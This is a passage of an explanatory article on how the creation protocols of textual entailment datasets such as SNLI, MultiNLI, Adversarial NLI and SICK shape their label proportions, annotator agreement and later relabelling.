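# How the way a textual entailment dataset is made shapes its labels

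## What is an entailment dataset, and how is one made?

Textual entailment is a relation between two short texts, a premise and a hypothesis. The premise entails the hypothesis when someone who has read the premise would take the hypothesis to be true. For example, "A woman is talking on the phone while standing next to a dog" entails "A woman is on the phone" but not "A woman is walking her dog". An entailment dataset is a collection of such pairs, each labeled with the relation between its two texts. Researchers in natural language processing use these datasets to measure how well a program draws conclusions from text. Since 2015, when collections of several hundred thousand pairs began to appear, they have also used them to train neural networks.

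The task is called both recognising textual entailment (RTE) and natural language inference (NLI). *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (Poliak, 2020) notes that many papers treat the names as synonyms. Poliak prefers RTE, although he wishes the field had chosen "inference" over "entailment", which has a stricter meaning in linguistics.

Such pairs rarely exist ready-made, so someone has to produce the hypotheses and decide the labels. The procedure for doing both is the dataset's creation protocol, and it has considerable influence on which labels appear and how often.

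### What counts as entailment

The usual working definition comes from the first public competition on the task, which a European research network called PASCAL ran in 2005. Dagan, Glickman and Magnini (2006), in *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge*, wrote that a text T entails a hypothesis H when, typically, "a human reading T would infer that H is most likely true". They meant this as an operational definition that matched the criterion they gave their annotators. An earlier version, in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), lacks the words "most likely" and refers only to what people would typically infer from the meaning of T. Under the guidelines in both versions, however, annotators had to accept inferences that were very probable but not certain. By 2011 the US standards institute, NIST, was quoting the later wording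 as the standard definition in its guidelines to the *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011).

Formal semantics uses a stricter definition, under which one text entails another if the second is true in every possible circumstance where the first is true. Dagan and colleagues print a pair that shows the difference. The premise mentions a shootout in May 1993 that killed a Mexican cardinal, and the hypothesis is that the cardinal died in 1993. He could have been badly wounded in the shooting and died of his wounds in 1994, so the premise does not strictly entail the hypothesis. The annotators still marked the pair as true. They could also use common background knowledge, such as that a company has a CEO, but not specialist facts, such as the price Yahoo paid for a particular firm.

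Textual entailment and strict entailment each include inferences that the other excludes, so textual entailment is not just a looser version of strict entailment. *Defining Textual Entailment* (Korman, Mack and colleagues, 2018) gives examples of both kinds. "There are Algerians in Paris" textually entails "There are Algerians in France", but the step is not logically guaranteed, since Paris could have belonged to another country. "Most of the passengers survived" leads readers to conclude that some died, although the sentence would still be true if everyone had lived. In the other direction, a self-contradictory premise strictly entails every sentence, and a set of axioms strictly entails theorems that would take a mathematician years to find, but no ordinary reader makes these inferences.

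The definition makes the label depend on what readers infer, even when nothing the text asserts supports the inference. Someone who reads "All your base are belong to us" will conclude that its author is not a native speaker of English, but Korman and colleagues point out that nothing the sentence asserts supports this. They propose that T entails H when a typical reader would be *justified* in inferring what H asserts from what T asserts. This standard is hard to apply when building a dataset, because a vote among annotators measures what people infer and cannot show whether they were justified. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls the purely descriptive approach "entailment by democracy" and accepts it as reasonable for studying entailment in everyday language, but testing logical competence requires a different approach.

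### Labels, gold labels and the majority baseline

The 2005 challenge had two labels, true and false. Most large datasets since then have three. Entailment means that, given the premise, the hypothesis is true; contradiction means that it is false; neutral means that it could be either. For the woman on the phone, "A woman is sleeping" is a contradiction and "A woman is walking her dog" is neutral. Two-way datasets usually combine neutral and contradiction into one label, "not-entailed".

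A pair's gold label is the single label that the dataset finally assigns to it. Usually several people label the pair, and the majority label becomes the gold label. Dagan and colleagues used a stricter method. They had a second judge label every pair without seeing its original context, then discarded the roughly 20% of pairs on which the two judges disagreed and another 13% that looked controversial. This removed a third of the data and left only pairs with unanimous labels.

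The simplest comparison for a program's score on a dataset is the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of a program that ignores the text and always gives the most frequent label. In a dataset of 300 pairs, with 100 for each of the three labels, always answering "neutral" is right in 100 cases, so the baseline is 33.3%. If neutral and contradiction are merged into not-entailed, always answering "not-entailed" is right in 200 cases, so the baseline doubles to 66.7% even though the sentences are the same. A score of 70% would be about 37 points above the three-way baseline and about 3 above the two-way one. *Inference is Everything* (White, Rastogi and colleagues, 2017) merged the labels of the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI) in this way and got 33.41% entailed and 66.59% not-entailed.

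### Three creation protocols

*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) tests whether a program can guess the label without seeing the premise, and whether that depends on how people made the dataset. It sorts ten datasets into three groups by protocol. In an elicited dataset, people saw a premise and wrote hypotheses to fit given labels. In a judged dataset, people labelled sentence pairs that an automatic procedure had put together. In a recast dataset, a program derived both the pairs and the labels from existing annotations for another task. The table lists the ten datasets with their sizes and their majority baselines on the test data, rounded to whole percentages.

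| Protocol | Dataset | Pairs | Labels | Majority baseline | Source of the hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicited | SNLI | 550,000 | 3 | 34% | Crowd workers, from photo captions |
| Elicited | MultiNLI | 425,000 | 3 | 36% | Crowd workers, from fiction, letters, telephone speech and other genres |
| Judged | SICK | 10,000 | 3 | 57% | Rules that expand or normalise existing sentences |
| Judged | ADD-1 | 5,000 | 2 | 85% | The premise with one adjective added or removed |
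| Judged | SciTail | 25,000 | 2 | 60% | School science questions joined to their answers |
| Judged | MPE | 10,000 | 3 | 42% | Simplified photo captions, each set against four other captions |
| Judged | JOCI | 30,000 | 3 | 57% | Systems that generate plausible facts from a premise |
| Recast | SPR | 150,000 | 2 | 65% | Templates filled from annotations of semantic roles |
| Recast | FN+ | 150,000 | 2 | 57% | The premise with one word replaced |
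| Recast | DPR | 3,400 | 2 | 50% | The premise with its pronoun replaced by a noun |

Baselines differ a great deal between datasets. A program that has learned nothing scores 85% on ADD-1. Datasets with the same number of labels can also differ in what those labels mean. SciTail's two labels are entailment and neutral, with no contradictions. JOCI's three labels were added later. Its crowd workers rated hypotheses on a five-point scale from impossible to very likely, and Poliak and colleagues converted the lowest rating to contradiction, the highest to entailment, and the three between to neutral. Different cutoffs would have changed the proportions of the labels.

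An invented premise, "A chef slices a large onion", shows what happens under each protocol.

Suppose first that the sentence goes to a crowd worker on an elicitation task like SNLI's. The instructions ask for one sentence that is true given the premise, one that might be true, and one that is false. The worker types "A person is cutting a vegetable", "The chef is preparing dinner" and "The chef is asleep", writing each sentence to fit a label set in advance. Because every premise yields one hypothesis per label, each label makes up about a third of the dataset whatever the premises are about, which is why the baselines for SNLI and MultiNLI are so close to 33%. For SNLI's development and test sets, further workers then labelled the pairs and the majority vote became the gold label, so a pair can end up with a label that its writer did not intend.

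Under a judging protocol, annotators label sentence pairs they did not write, and no one writes a sentence to fit a given label. From the premise "A chef slices a red onion", a program might drop the adjective to get "A chef slices an onion", or add one to get "A chef slices a large red onion", as in ADD-1. It might also borrow the caption of another photograph, say "A man is cooking outdoors", as in MPE. An annotator then reads the pair and chooses a label: entailed for "an onion", not-entailed for "a large red onion". The dataset's makers can influence the proportion of each label through their choice of pairs, but they learn the proportions only when the answers come in.

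The recast version relies on human work done earlier for another purpose. The annotations behind SPR come from a project on semantic roles, in which people saw a sentence with a verb and one of its arguments highlighted and answered questions on a scale from 1 to 5. They would presumably answer 5 when asked how likely it is that the onion changed during the slicing, and 1 when asked how likely it is that the onion chose to be involved. White and colleagues later used templates to turn such questions into statements, such as "The onion was changed by the slicing" and "The onion chose to be involved in the slicing". They labelled statements rated 4 or 5 as entailed and those rated 1 to 3 as not-entailed, though the people who gave the ratings were never asked about entailment. In DPR, the construction also determines how many pairs get each label. "The bird ate the pie and it died" yields one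 hypothesis in which the bird died and another in which the pie died, so half the pairs are entailed and half are not.

### Where the classes overlap

The datasets don't fit these categories neatly. FN+ counts as recast because the ratings behind it came from an earlier project on paraphrase. In that project, though, crowd workers compared the original sentence with a version that had one word changed, and rated how well the changed version kept the meaning. Annotators for a judged dataset do almost the same thing, and the main difference is the question they answer.

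White and colleagues had one annotator check 100 pairs from each of their three recast datasets, and 100 from SNLI for comparison. The annotator judged the labels correct for 98 of the DPR pairs, 94 of the SPR pairs, 85 of the FN+ pairs and 91 of the SNLI pairs. With one annotator and samples this small, gaps of a few points mean little, but the check gives no reason to think that automatic labels are generally worse than elicited ones. Nobody read the other 300,000 or so recast pairs before they were released.

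The judged class is also broad because its definition requires only that a human did the labelling. Crowd workers did most of it in the five datasets that Poliak and colleagues put there, but a panel of linguists would also qualify. The first PASCAL dataset, which is not among the ten, is harder to place. Its annotators selected some pairs from the web and from the output of existing systems, and wrote other hypotheses themselves, for instance in the style of a school reading test. They shortened sentences, replaced pronouns and corrected the grammar of machine translations. Each annotator judged their own pairs, and a colleague then judged them again. The organisers also wanted equal numbers of true and false pairs. Because the annotators had helped make the text and were working towards a quota, the dataset lies partway between judging and elicitation. FraCaS, a set of about 350 problems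 from the 1990s, falls outside the scheme because linguists wrote the premises, the hypotheses and the answers.

Language models have created new kinds of cases since 2018. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, extend elicitation to hypotheses that a model writes. Keinan and Tsarfaty (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks*, built a Hebrew dataset of 173,460 pairs from existing question-answering, summarisation and paraphrase data, using a different method for each label. For entailments, they used the existing annotations and had a language model rewrite each question and its answer as a statement. For contradictions, they used rules to change a detail in an entailed hypothesis, such as a name or a year, and a second model to discard the failures. For neutral pairs, they matched a premise with a similar hypothesis from a different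 document. Two native speakers relabelled 315 of the pairs and agreed with the automatic label on 83% and 89% of them. "Recast" is still the best description of the dataset, since the entailments rest on earlier human annotation. However, a model made the final decision on each contradiction pair, which a person would have made in a judged dataset.

Poliak's 2020 survey sorts datasets that target particular linguistic phenomena by whether the work was fully automatic, partly automatic or manual. This handles mixed cases better, but it gives less information about whether the label came before or after the hypothesis, which separates elicited from judged data.

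### Two meanings of "label distribution"

The literature uses "label distribution" in two senses that are easy to confuse. One is the share of each label across a whole dataset, such as SNLI's near-equal thirds, for which "label proportions" is a clearer name. The other is how annotators divided over a single pair, which is better called the "annotator distribution".

Suppose that five people label each of the three pairs the crowd worker wrote about the chef. All five choose entailment for "A person is cutting a vegetable". For "The chef is preparing dinner", three choose neutral and two choose entailment because they assume that a chef cutting an onion is making dinner. For "The chef is asleep", four choose contradiction and one chooses neutral because the sentence could be about another chef. A majority vote discards the minority answers and gives one gold label of each kind, so each label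 makes up a third of the dataset. Of the fifteen individual answers, however, seven were entailment, four neutral and four contradiction, or 47%, 27% and 27%.

That loss doesn't matter if the two outvoted annotators were careless, since the vote corrects their mistake. But if they read the sentence sensibly and differently, the vote discards information about how people understand it. Poliak reports that Pavlick and Kwiatkowski in 2019 attributed much disagreement to such differences in reading, and argued for scoring models on how well they predict the full spread of human answers to each pair.

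## What happens to the labels when crowd workers write the hypotheses?

In an elicited dataset, workers are given a label and write a sentence to fit it. The best-known example is SNLI, which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. It has 570,152 pairs, with hypotheses written by untrained workers. Earlier datasets with human labels were too small for training neural networks. The PASCAL challenges offered fewer than a thousand pairs each, and SICK had 4,500 for training.

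### Three boxes under a caption

The premises come from Flickr30k, a collection of about 160,000 captions for some 30,000 photographs. Crowd workers wrote the captions for an earlier project, so the captions describe what the pictures show. A photographer might have written "Our trip to the Olympic Peninsula" instead. About 4,000 more pairs, all in the training set, use captions from Visual Genome instead of Flickr30k.

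On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, each worker saw a caption without its photograph and filled three boxes with new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the examples in the instructions were "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". The last is false because the dogs can't run and sit at the same time. An FAQ page included warnings against shortcuts, such as reusing one sentence for many captions, which a few workers had tried. About 2,500 people took part. They earned 10 to 50 cents per task, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for SNLI*.

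Bowman and colleagues withheld the photographs so that a reader could work out every label from the text alone. A worker who saw that the dogs were brown might have written "The dogs are brown" as a definitely true sentence, but anyone with only the caption would label it neutral.

Using captions also helped with the harder problem of deciding when two sentences contradict each other. A report of a boat sinking in the Pacific contradicts a report of a boat sinking in the Atlantic if both are about the same accident, but the pair is neutral if there were two accidents. Neither assumption works as a general rule. If sentences may always concern different events, only universal claims can contradict each other. But "I had a sandwich for lunch today" would contradict "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" if sentences must always concern the same event. With captions, both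 sentences describe a single photograph. A worker who reads "A dog is lying in the grass" can assume that there is one prominent dog and write something false about it. Bowman and colleagues say this greatly reduces the problem without removing it.

The three boxes encouraged workers to write in different ways. For *The Stanford NLI Corpus Revisited* (2016), Bowman, the dataset's first author, tagged 100 random test pairs by hand. In nine of them, the hypothesis repeated most of the premise and added a detail, such as an adjective or "in a pond", and eight of those nine were neutral. The three hypotheses of the form "There is an X" were all entailments. These counts are too small for reliable frequencies, but habits like these are one source of the give-away words discussed later.

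### Why each label gets a third

Every completed task adds one pair with each label, so the labels are equally common whatever the captions contain. A short caption such as "A dog" entails little beyond "An animal", while a long, detailed caption entails dozens of sentences, but each contributes exactly one entailment. Bowman and colleagues intended this balance, describing the task as "forcing the data to be balanced among these classes".

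The balance of labels is convenient for training and scoring a classifier, since no label is rare and the majority baseline is as low as possible. But a third of SNLI is neutral because its makers asked crowd workers for one neutral sentence for every two others, so that share is not an estimate of how often one sentence neither entails nor contradicts another in real text.

In *Ordinal Common-sense Inference*, Zhang, Duh and colleagues (2016) point out that in running text, by contrast, a sentence almost never follows from another, because it would then add no information. They asked crowd workers to rate how likely the second or third sentence of a short story was, given the first. The workers rated a large proportion of these sentences as "plausible", the middle of a five-point scale, and fewer as likely or very likely.

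There is no true proportion of neutral pairs for a dataset to match. The proportion depends on how the pairs are chosen and on whether readers assume that both sentences describe the same scene. Two sentences picked at random from a newspaper are usually neutral if they can be about different events. Many of these pairs would become contradictions if readers assumed, as in SNLI, that both sentences describe a single photograph. Bowman's sample of 100 contained two pairs of unrelated sentences, and both were labeled contradictions.

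### What the second round of labelling changed

Bowman and colleagues sent about 57,000 of the pairs, roughly a tenth, to four more workers each. These workers saw the two sentences and chose one of the three labels. After finding some random guessing in an early batch, the researchers restricted the job to about 30 trusted workers. Each of these pairs had five labels, including the one its writer intended, and any label with at least three votes became the gold label.

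All five labels agreed on 58.3% of the pairs. The gold label matched the author's intended label on 91.2% and differed from it on 6.8%. The remaining 2.0% had no gold label because no label had a majority. The 91.2% figure slightly overstates how often validators agreed with the author, because the author's own label is one of the five votes and needs only two more for a majority. Individual validators chose the author's label 85.8% of the time.

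Raw agreement includes some agreement by luck, and Fleiss' kappa corrects for this. Let *P* be the chance that two annotators of the same pair agree, averaged over all pairs, and let *Pₑ* be the chance that they would agree if everyone picked labels at random in the overall proportions. Then

κ = (*P* − *Pₑ*) / (1 − *Pₑ*),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than luck. When three labels each take about a third of the votes, *Pₑ* is 3 × (1/3)², or 1/3. SNLI's overall kappa of 0.70 therefore means that two annotators agreed about 80% of the time.

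Kappa, calculated for each label against the other two combined, was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. These figures imply that when one annotator labels a pair a contradiction, a second will do the same about 85% of the time, compared with about 81% for entailment and 73% for neutral. Bowman and colleagues think the kappas probably understate agreement because there were many annotators and they shared the work unevenly.

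Annotators can read a neutral pair as either entailment or contradiction. In one pair from the development set, the premise is "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella" and the hypothesis is "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella". Three people, including the person who wrote the hypothesis, chose neutral, one chose entailment and one chose contradiction. *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another* (2023) found that in both SNLI and MultiNLI, neutral was the most common label among pairs with low agreement and the least common among pairs with perfect agreement.

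Because the vote can overrule the author, it can also upset the even split between the three labels. All 10,000 test pairs went through validation, and 176 ended up with no gold label. *Natural Language Inference and the Dataset*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, lists the rest as 3,368 entailments (34.3%), 3,237 contradictions (32.9%) and 3,219 neutral pairs (32.8%). If the test set is typical, about 680 of its pairs changed label, but each label's share stayed within about a percentage point of a third because most of the changes cancelled out.

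The training set's labels changed even less, since validators saw only about 7% of it. Nearly all of its labels record only which box a worker typed the hypothesis into. Potts (2020), a co-author of SNLI, counted the labels for a Stanford course and found 183,416 entailments, 183,187 contradictions and 182,764 neutral pairs.

### MultiNLI: other texts, the same boxes

SNLI's captions describe what people can see at one moment, so they rarely involve time, belief or obligation. By 2017 the best models were within a few points of human accuracy on them. In response, *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MultiNLI, which has about 433,000 pairs. Its premises come from ten genres, including telephone calls, government reports, travel guides, fundraising letters, fiction and the official report on the attacks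 of 11 September 2001. They average 22 words, compared with 14 in SNLI. All ten genres appear in the development and test sets, but only five appear in the training set, so researchers can also test a model on kinds of text it has not trained on.

The 2,500 Mechanical Turk workers were replaced by 387 people hired through the platform Hybrid. Since there was no photo to caption, their instructions were to write sentences that were definitely correct, possibly correct or definitely incorrect about "the situation or event in the line". The prompt had five versions for different genres, including a separate one for the 9/11 report because of its potentially emotional content.

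Workers again filled in three boxes, and four other workers validated each example, this time in the full development and test sets. The results barely differ from SNLI's.

| Validation result | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| All five labels agree | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| An individual label matches the gold label | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| An individual label matches the author's | 85.8% | 85.2% |
| Gold label matches the author's | 91.2% | 92.6% |
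| Gold label differs from the author's | 6.8% | 5.6% |
| No gold label | 2.0% | 1.8% |

Individual labels matched the gold label almost as often for telephone transcripts (88.3%) as for SNLI's photo captions (89.0%), and the ten genres range only from 87.1% to 90.1%. This may be because workers in both projects wrote sentences to be clearly true, clearly false or clearly open, and could choose an easy case for any premise. But the two projects also differed in their pay and workers, so this comparison can't establish the reason.

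MultiNLI shows the effects of the quota and the vote separately. Potts counted 130,903 contradictions, 130,900 neutral pairs and 130,899 entailments in the training set, where nobody checked the labels. In the test sets, where validators voted, the most frequent label makes up 36.5% of the pairs in genres that also appear in training and 35.6% in the other genres. So the quota produced almost exact thirds, and the vote raised the largest label's share to two or three points above a third.

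### Adversarial NLI: writing to fool a model

In *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), workers also wrote hypotheses to fit an assigned label, but they tried to fool a trained model. Each worker received a passage of several sentences and a label, and wrote a hypothesis. The model then predicted the label, and the worker saw its probability for each of the three labels. If the prediction was wrong, the task was over. If it was right, the worker tried again with the same passage and label, up to five times in the first round of collection and ten times in the two later rounds. After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model for the next one.

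When a hypothesis fooled the model, two other people checked its label, and a third joined if they didn't both agree with the writer. This step mattered far more than in SNLI. In the first round, the model disagreed with the writer on 29.7% of the examples, but checkers confirmed the writer's label on only 18.3% of all examples, so more than a third of the model's apparent errors were not confirmed. In the later rounds, about half were not. A wrong label can easily make a good model look mistaken, and writers under pressure to fool the model evidently produced many mislabeled pairs.

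The development and test sets contain only pairs that fooled the model and passed the check. The training sets also include hypotheses that the model guessed correctly, which nobody checked. Labels are almost evenly balanced in the development and test sets, which each have 334 entailments, 333 neutral pairs and 333 contradictions in the first two rounds, and 402, 402 and 396 in the third. Nie and colleagues balanced the test sets deliberately. The training sets, shown below with Potts's figures for how often the model's guess matched the final label, have far more neutral pairs than contradictions.

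| Round | Training pairs | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Model's guess matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,946 | 31.7% | 41.6% | 26.7% | 82% |
| 2 | 45,460 | 31.8% | 46.1% | 22.1% | 93% |
| 3 | 100,459 | 32.1% | 40.6% | 27.3% | 92% |
| All | 162,865 | 32.0% | 42.2% | 25.8% | 91% |

Nie and colleagues don't explain the surplus of neutral pairs, but it may come from the procedure. Every failed attempt becomes a training pair with the assigned label, so a label on which the model is hard to fool collects more pairs. Suppose that 300 tasks are divided equally among the three labels, and that writers need on average seven attempts for neutral, five for entailment and four for contradiction. This would produce 700 neutral pairs, 500 entailments and 400 contradictions, or 44%, 31% and 25%, which is close to the real proportions. These attempt counts are invented, but they would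 make sense if the models tended to answer "neutral" in uncertain cases, which would make them harder to fool on neutral pairs than on the rest.

Checkers could also have added to the surplus of neutral labels. When two of them agreed on a different label from the writer's, the pair went into the training set with the checkers' label, which may often have been neutral. This can't explain the whole surplus if the writers received the three labels equally often. In round 2, the neutral share is almost 13 percentage points above a third, but only about 9% of pairs failed a check, and some of those were thrown away.

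Label proportions can also shift when workers aren't trying to fool a model. For *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), crowd workers wrote entailments and contradictions over 20 rounds, and the researchers discarded pairs with low agreement. Contradictions made up 58.5% of the pairs written without a model, 56.3% of those written to fool a fixed model and 54.6% of those written to fool one that changed between rounds.

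Agreement in Adversarial NLI looks similar to SNLI's. On the development and test sets, Fleiss' kappa for the writer and the first two checkers is 0.72 in round 1, 0.69 in round 2 and 0.68 in round 3, against 0.70 for SNLI. But these figures are not directly comparable. The Adversarial NLI sets contain only pairs whose label was confirmed by both of the first two checkers, or by one of them and a third, while SNLI's figure includes pairs on which no three people agreed. The wording of the neutral option also changed, from something that "might be" true in SNLI to "neither definitely correct nor definitely incorrect" in Adversarial NLI. *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another* treats these as incompatible ideas of neutrality.

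### What writers never think of

The main argument for having crowd workers write hypotheses is scale. Workers wrote only three short sentences per task and didn't need to be experts, so SNLI could grow to about a hundred times the size of earlier datasets of its type. Free writing also gives more natural and varied sentences than editing existing ones by rule. Williams and colleagues found that only 2.5% of SNLI's hypotheses, and 0.9% of MultiNLI's, could be produced just by deleting words from the premise. Bowman judged that 47 of his 100 pairs required everyday knowledge, such as the fact that making a snow angel means playing in snow. Because the writer knows which scene both sentences describe, this method also avoids much of the uncertainty about whether they concern the same event.

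Zhang and colleagues object that people can judge many inferences they would never think to write. Anyone will confirm that a dog is larger than a pencil, but people did not mention facts of this kind when they listed the features of things in an earlier psychological study that Zhang and colleagues cite. A person who walks into a room is very likely blinking and breathing, but hardly anyone would write that as a caption. An elicited dataset therefore samples the inferences that come to mind when people are asked to write a hypothesis, and these may be a small and unrepresentative part of those that readers accept. Poliak and colleagues repeat the objection in their account of SNLI.

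Validators can correct labels, but they see only the hypotheses that crowd workers wrote. A dataset can therefore have excellent agreement on its labels and still cover a narrow range of inferences.

Zhang and colleagues offer some evidence that the range is narrower. They collected new ratings, on their five-point scale of likelihood, for 2,976 pairs from SNLI and for 6,375 pairs with the same premises but hypotheses generated by a program. A simple statistical model predicted the ratings less well for the generated hypotheses, with a mean squared error of 2.74 against 1.96 for the human ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater variety of the generated sentences. That is plausible, but there are other explanations. The ratings of the generated pairs were more spread out, so always guessing the average gave an error of 2.89 for them and 2.39 for the human ones. Generated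 sentences can also be strange, and workers rejected about a quarter of all those in the project as making no sense.

The hypotheses that crowd workers write also contain stereotypes. Hugging Face's card for SNLI cites a 2017 study by Rudinger and colleagues that found strong evidence of gender stereotypes in the dataset's wording, and examples of workers writing pejorative language. Replacing the workers with language models does not remove the problem. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* reports that words for men were associated with violence, work and physical activity in both the human-written and model-written versions of SNLI.

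Writers for Adversarial NLI had to keep trying until the model failed, which put some pressure on them to go beyond their first idea. They needed 3.4 attempts on average in round 1 and 6.4 in the later rounds. But this also biases the examples towards whatever the current model gets wrong. In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) had an expert record which kinds of reasoning decided the label of each development pair. Numbers mattered in 41% of the pairs from round 1 and 38% of those from round 2, but in only 20% of those from round 3. Williams et al. suggest that once a model has trained on the numerical examples its predecessor got wrong, it gets more of them right, so fewer reach the next development set. However, the passages also changed. The first two rounds used only Wikipedia, whose articles often open with dates, and the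 third added news, fiction and other sources.

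## What happens when crowd workers judge pairs they did not write?

Unlike SNLI, a dataset whose workers only judge pairs has no quota for each label, so the workers can find only the relations already in the pairs. If the pipeline never pairs a sentence with one that contradicts it, the dataset will contain no contradictions, however carefully people label it.

Most pipelines mix several kinds of pair, and the mix largely determines the label proportions. If kind *k* makes up a share *wₖ* of the pairs, and judges label a fraction *pₖ* of that kind as entailment, then

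share of entailment = Σ *wₖpₖ*.

Suppose judges label 80% of near-paraphrases and 2% of randomly matched sentence pairs as entailment. A dataset with equal numbers of the two is 41% entailment. With three random pairs for every near-paraphrase, the figure falls to 21.5%, even though no judgment has changed. The dataset's makers can also change the proportions through the instructions they give judges and the pairs they later discard.

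### SICK: thirteen pairs from two captions

Marelli, Menini and colleagues (2014), in *A SICK cure for the evaluation of compositional distributional semantic models*, introduced SICK to test programs that compute the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its words. They wanted sentences in which negation, synonyms and word order mattered, but names, idioms and facts about the world did not.

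*SemEval-2014 Task 1* (Marelli, Bentivogli and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team built the dataset, which they also used for a public competition. They started from 1,500 pairs of existing sentences, half of them pairs of captions for the same photograph and half from a collection of descriptions of short videos. They simplified each sentence, then derived up to three new ones from it. For example, they turned "A sea turtle is hunting for fish" into a near-paraphrase ("A sea turtle is hunting for food"), a contradiction ("A sea turtle is not hunting for fish") and a rearrangement of the same words ("A fish is hunting for a turtle in the sea"). They did the same with the other sentence in that pair, "The turtle is following the fish".

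They then paired the two simplified sentences with each other and with each of the six new sentences, making 13 pairs. They also added some pairs of completely unrelated sentences.

Ten people judged each pair, five in each order, and the majority decided the label. The final dataset has 5,595 neutral pairs (56.9%), 2,821 entailments (28.7%) and 1,424 contradictions (14.5%).

The pairing step accounts for much of this skew. Only six of the 13 pairs match a sentence with a variant of itself: two near-paraphrases, two contradictions and two rearrangements. The other seven combine material from two different captions, and nobody designed the relation between the two sentences. For example, "A sea turtle is hunting for fish" and "The turtle is following the red fish" are probably neutral. The unrelated pairs add more neutral labels.

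Most of the contradictions, by contrast, come from the sentences written to contradict. One team in the competition found that it could detect 86.4% of the contradictions by looking only for negative words. The contradictions' share of the dataset is also close to two in 13, or 15.4%. That match may be partly luck, since the 1,500 original pairs could have yielded at most 19,500 new ones, and SICK has about half that number.

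Marelli and colleagues split the data so that each label had almost the same share in the training and test sets. Neutral pairs, for example, make up 56.9% of each. But the mix still affects how systems compare. In *SICK through the SemEval glasses* (2016), Bentivogli, Bernardi and colleagues found that many of the competing systems were quite sensitive to changes in the proportions of the different types of pair.

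### Conflicting accounts of how SICK was made

Later papers disagree about who or what edited the sentences. *SCITAIL* (Khot, Sabharwal and Clark, 2018) says that rules created SICK automatically. *Curing the SICK and Other NLI Maladies* (Kalouli, Hu and colleagues, 2023) also describes rules, but adds that a native speaker checked the results and removed ungrammatical sentences. The competition paper mentions "transformations with predictable effects" but does not specify whether a person or a program made them. Who made the edits has little effect on the label proportions, because the same list of transformations determines which relations are likely.

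A more important disagreement is about how the labels were made. According to Poliak and colleagues, workers rated how related the two sentences were, and these ratings were then converted into the three labels. But Marelli and colleagues report that workers made two separate judgments, one of relatedness on a five-point scale and one of entailment. Their counts, added together here for the two halves of the dataset, rule out a conversion.

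| Average relatedness | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1 | 922 | 0 |
| 2–3 | 2 | 1,253 | 118 |
| 3–4 | 136 | 2,742 | 994 |
| 4–5 | 2,682 | 678 | 312 |

Relatedness ratings can't be converted into entailment labels because no cutoffs separate the labels. Most contradictions are rated between 3 and 4, but that range also contains almost three times as many neutral pairs. People rate a sentence and its negation as fairly closely related because both are about the same thing.

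### What corrections did to SICK's proportions

SICK's workers saw a short example of each label but, unlike SNLI's workers, had no guidance on whether two sentences described the same scene. They could reasonably disagree about how to label the pair "A fearful little boy is on a climbing wall" and "A fearful little boy is on the ground", depending on whether they imagined one boy or two.

These disagreements are visible in the data because people judged each pair in both orders. If A contradicts B, then B should contradict A. *Correcting Contradictions* (Kalouli, Real and de Paiva, 2017) reports 611 pairs that broke this rule. In 327 of them, the first sentence contradicted the second, but the second was neutral towards the first. In 276 it was the other way round, and in eight the first sentence entailed the second while the second contradicted the first.

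That is only 6% of SICK, but it is large compared with the 1,424 official contradictions. The official label gives the relation from the first sentence to the second, so 23% of those contradictions held in only one direction.

The effect of correcting the labels depends on what one assumes about the boys. If all 611 pairs became contradictions, the share of contradictions would rise from 14.5% to 17.4%, and the neutral share would fall from 56.9% to 54.1%. If they all became neutral, the share of contradictions would fall to 11.1% and the neutral share would rise to 60.3%.

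Kalouli and colleagues assumed that both sentences described the same people and events only if each sentence had a single main action and the two were close in meaning. They therefore labelled "A man is getting off the car" and "A man is getting into a car" as a contradiction. They labelled pairs that were too different to compare as neutral, and removed others that were ungrammatical, meaningless or mislabelled. They considered making all the doubtful pairs neutral, but fewer than half of SICK's pairs had any other label, and they didn't want to reduce that number further.

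The same group had already rechecked 1,513 pairs in which the first sentence entailed the second but not the reverse. The most common confusion was between one-way and two-way entailment. Correcting it makes the dataset more accurate but does not change the official proportions, because the first sentence entails the second in both cases.

Corrections can also be wrong. In 2020, Hu and colleagues examined about 400 pairs where these corrected labels differed from the originals and found issues with roughly 100.

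The 2023 project relabelled the whole dataset. Kalouli and colleagues first ran five programs that draw inferences by logical rules. They accepted an original label of entailment or contradiction if at least three programs agreed with it, and a neutral label if all five did. This left about 3,100 pairs, nearly a third of the dataset, which the five researchers labelled by hand over two years.

For 1,070 pairs, all five programs answered "neutral" where the crowd had chosen something else. The crowd had labeled 719 of these entailments and 351 contradictions, about a quarter of the total for each label. The programs answer "neutral" whenever they can't find a proof, so many of the crowd's labels may well be right. But if all these pairs were relabeled neutral, the neutral share would rise from 57% to about 68%.

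The researchers concluded that no set of guidelines could give every pair a single satisfactory label. They proposed separating strict logic from common sense. "The woman is cutting a tomato" does not strictly entail "The woman is slicing a tomato", since she could be cutting it into squares, but most people would accept the inference. Under such a scheme, SICK no longer has one correct set of label proportions, because the share of neutral pairs depends partly on which standard the reader applies.

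### Multiple Premise Entailment: two sources of captions

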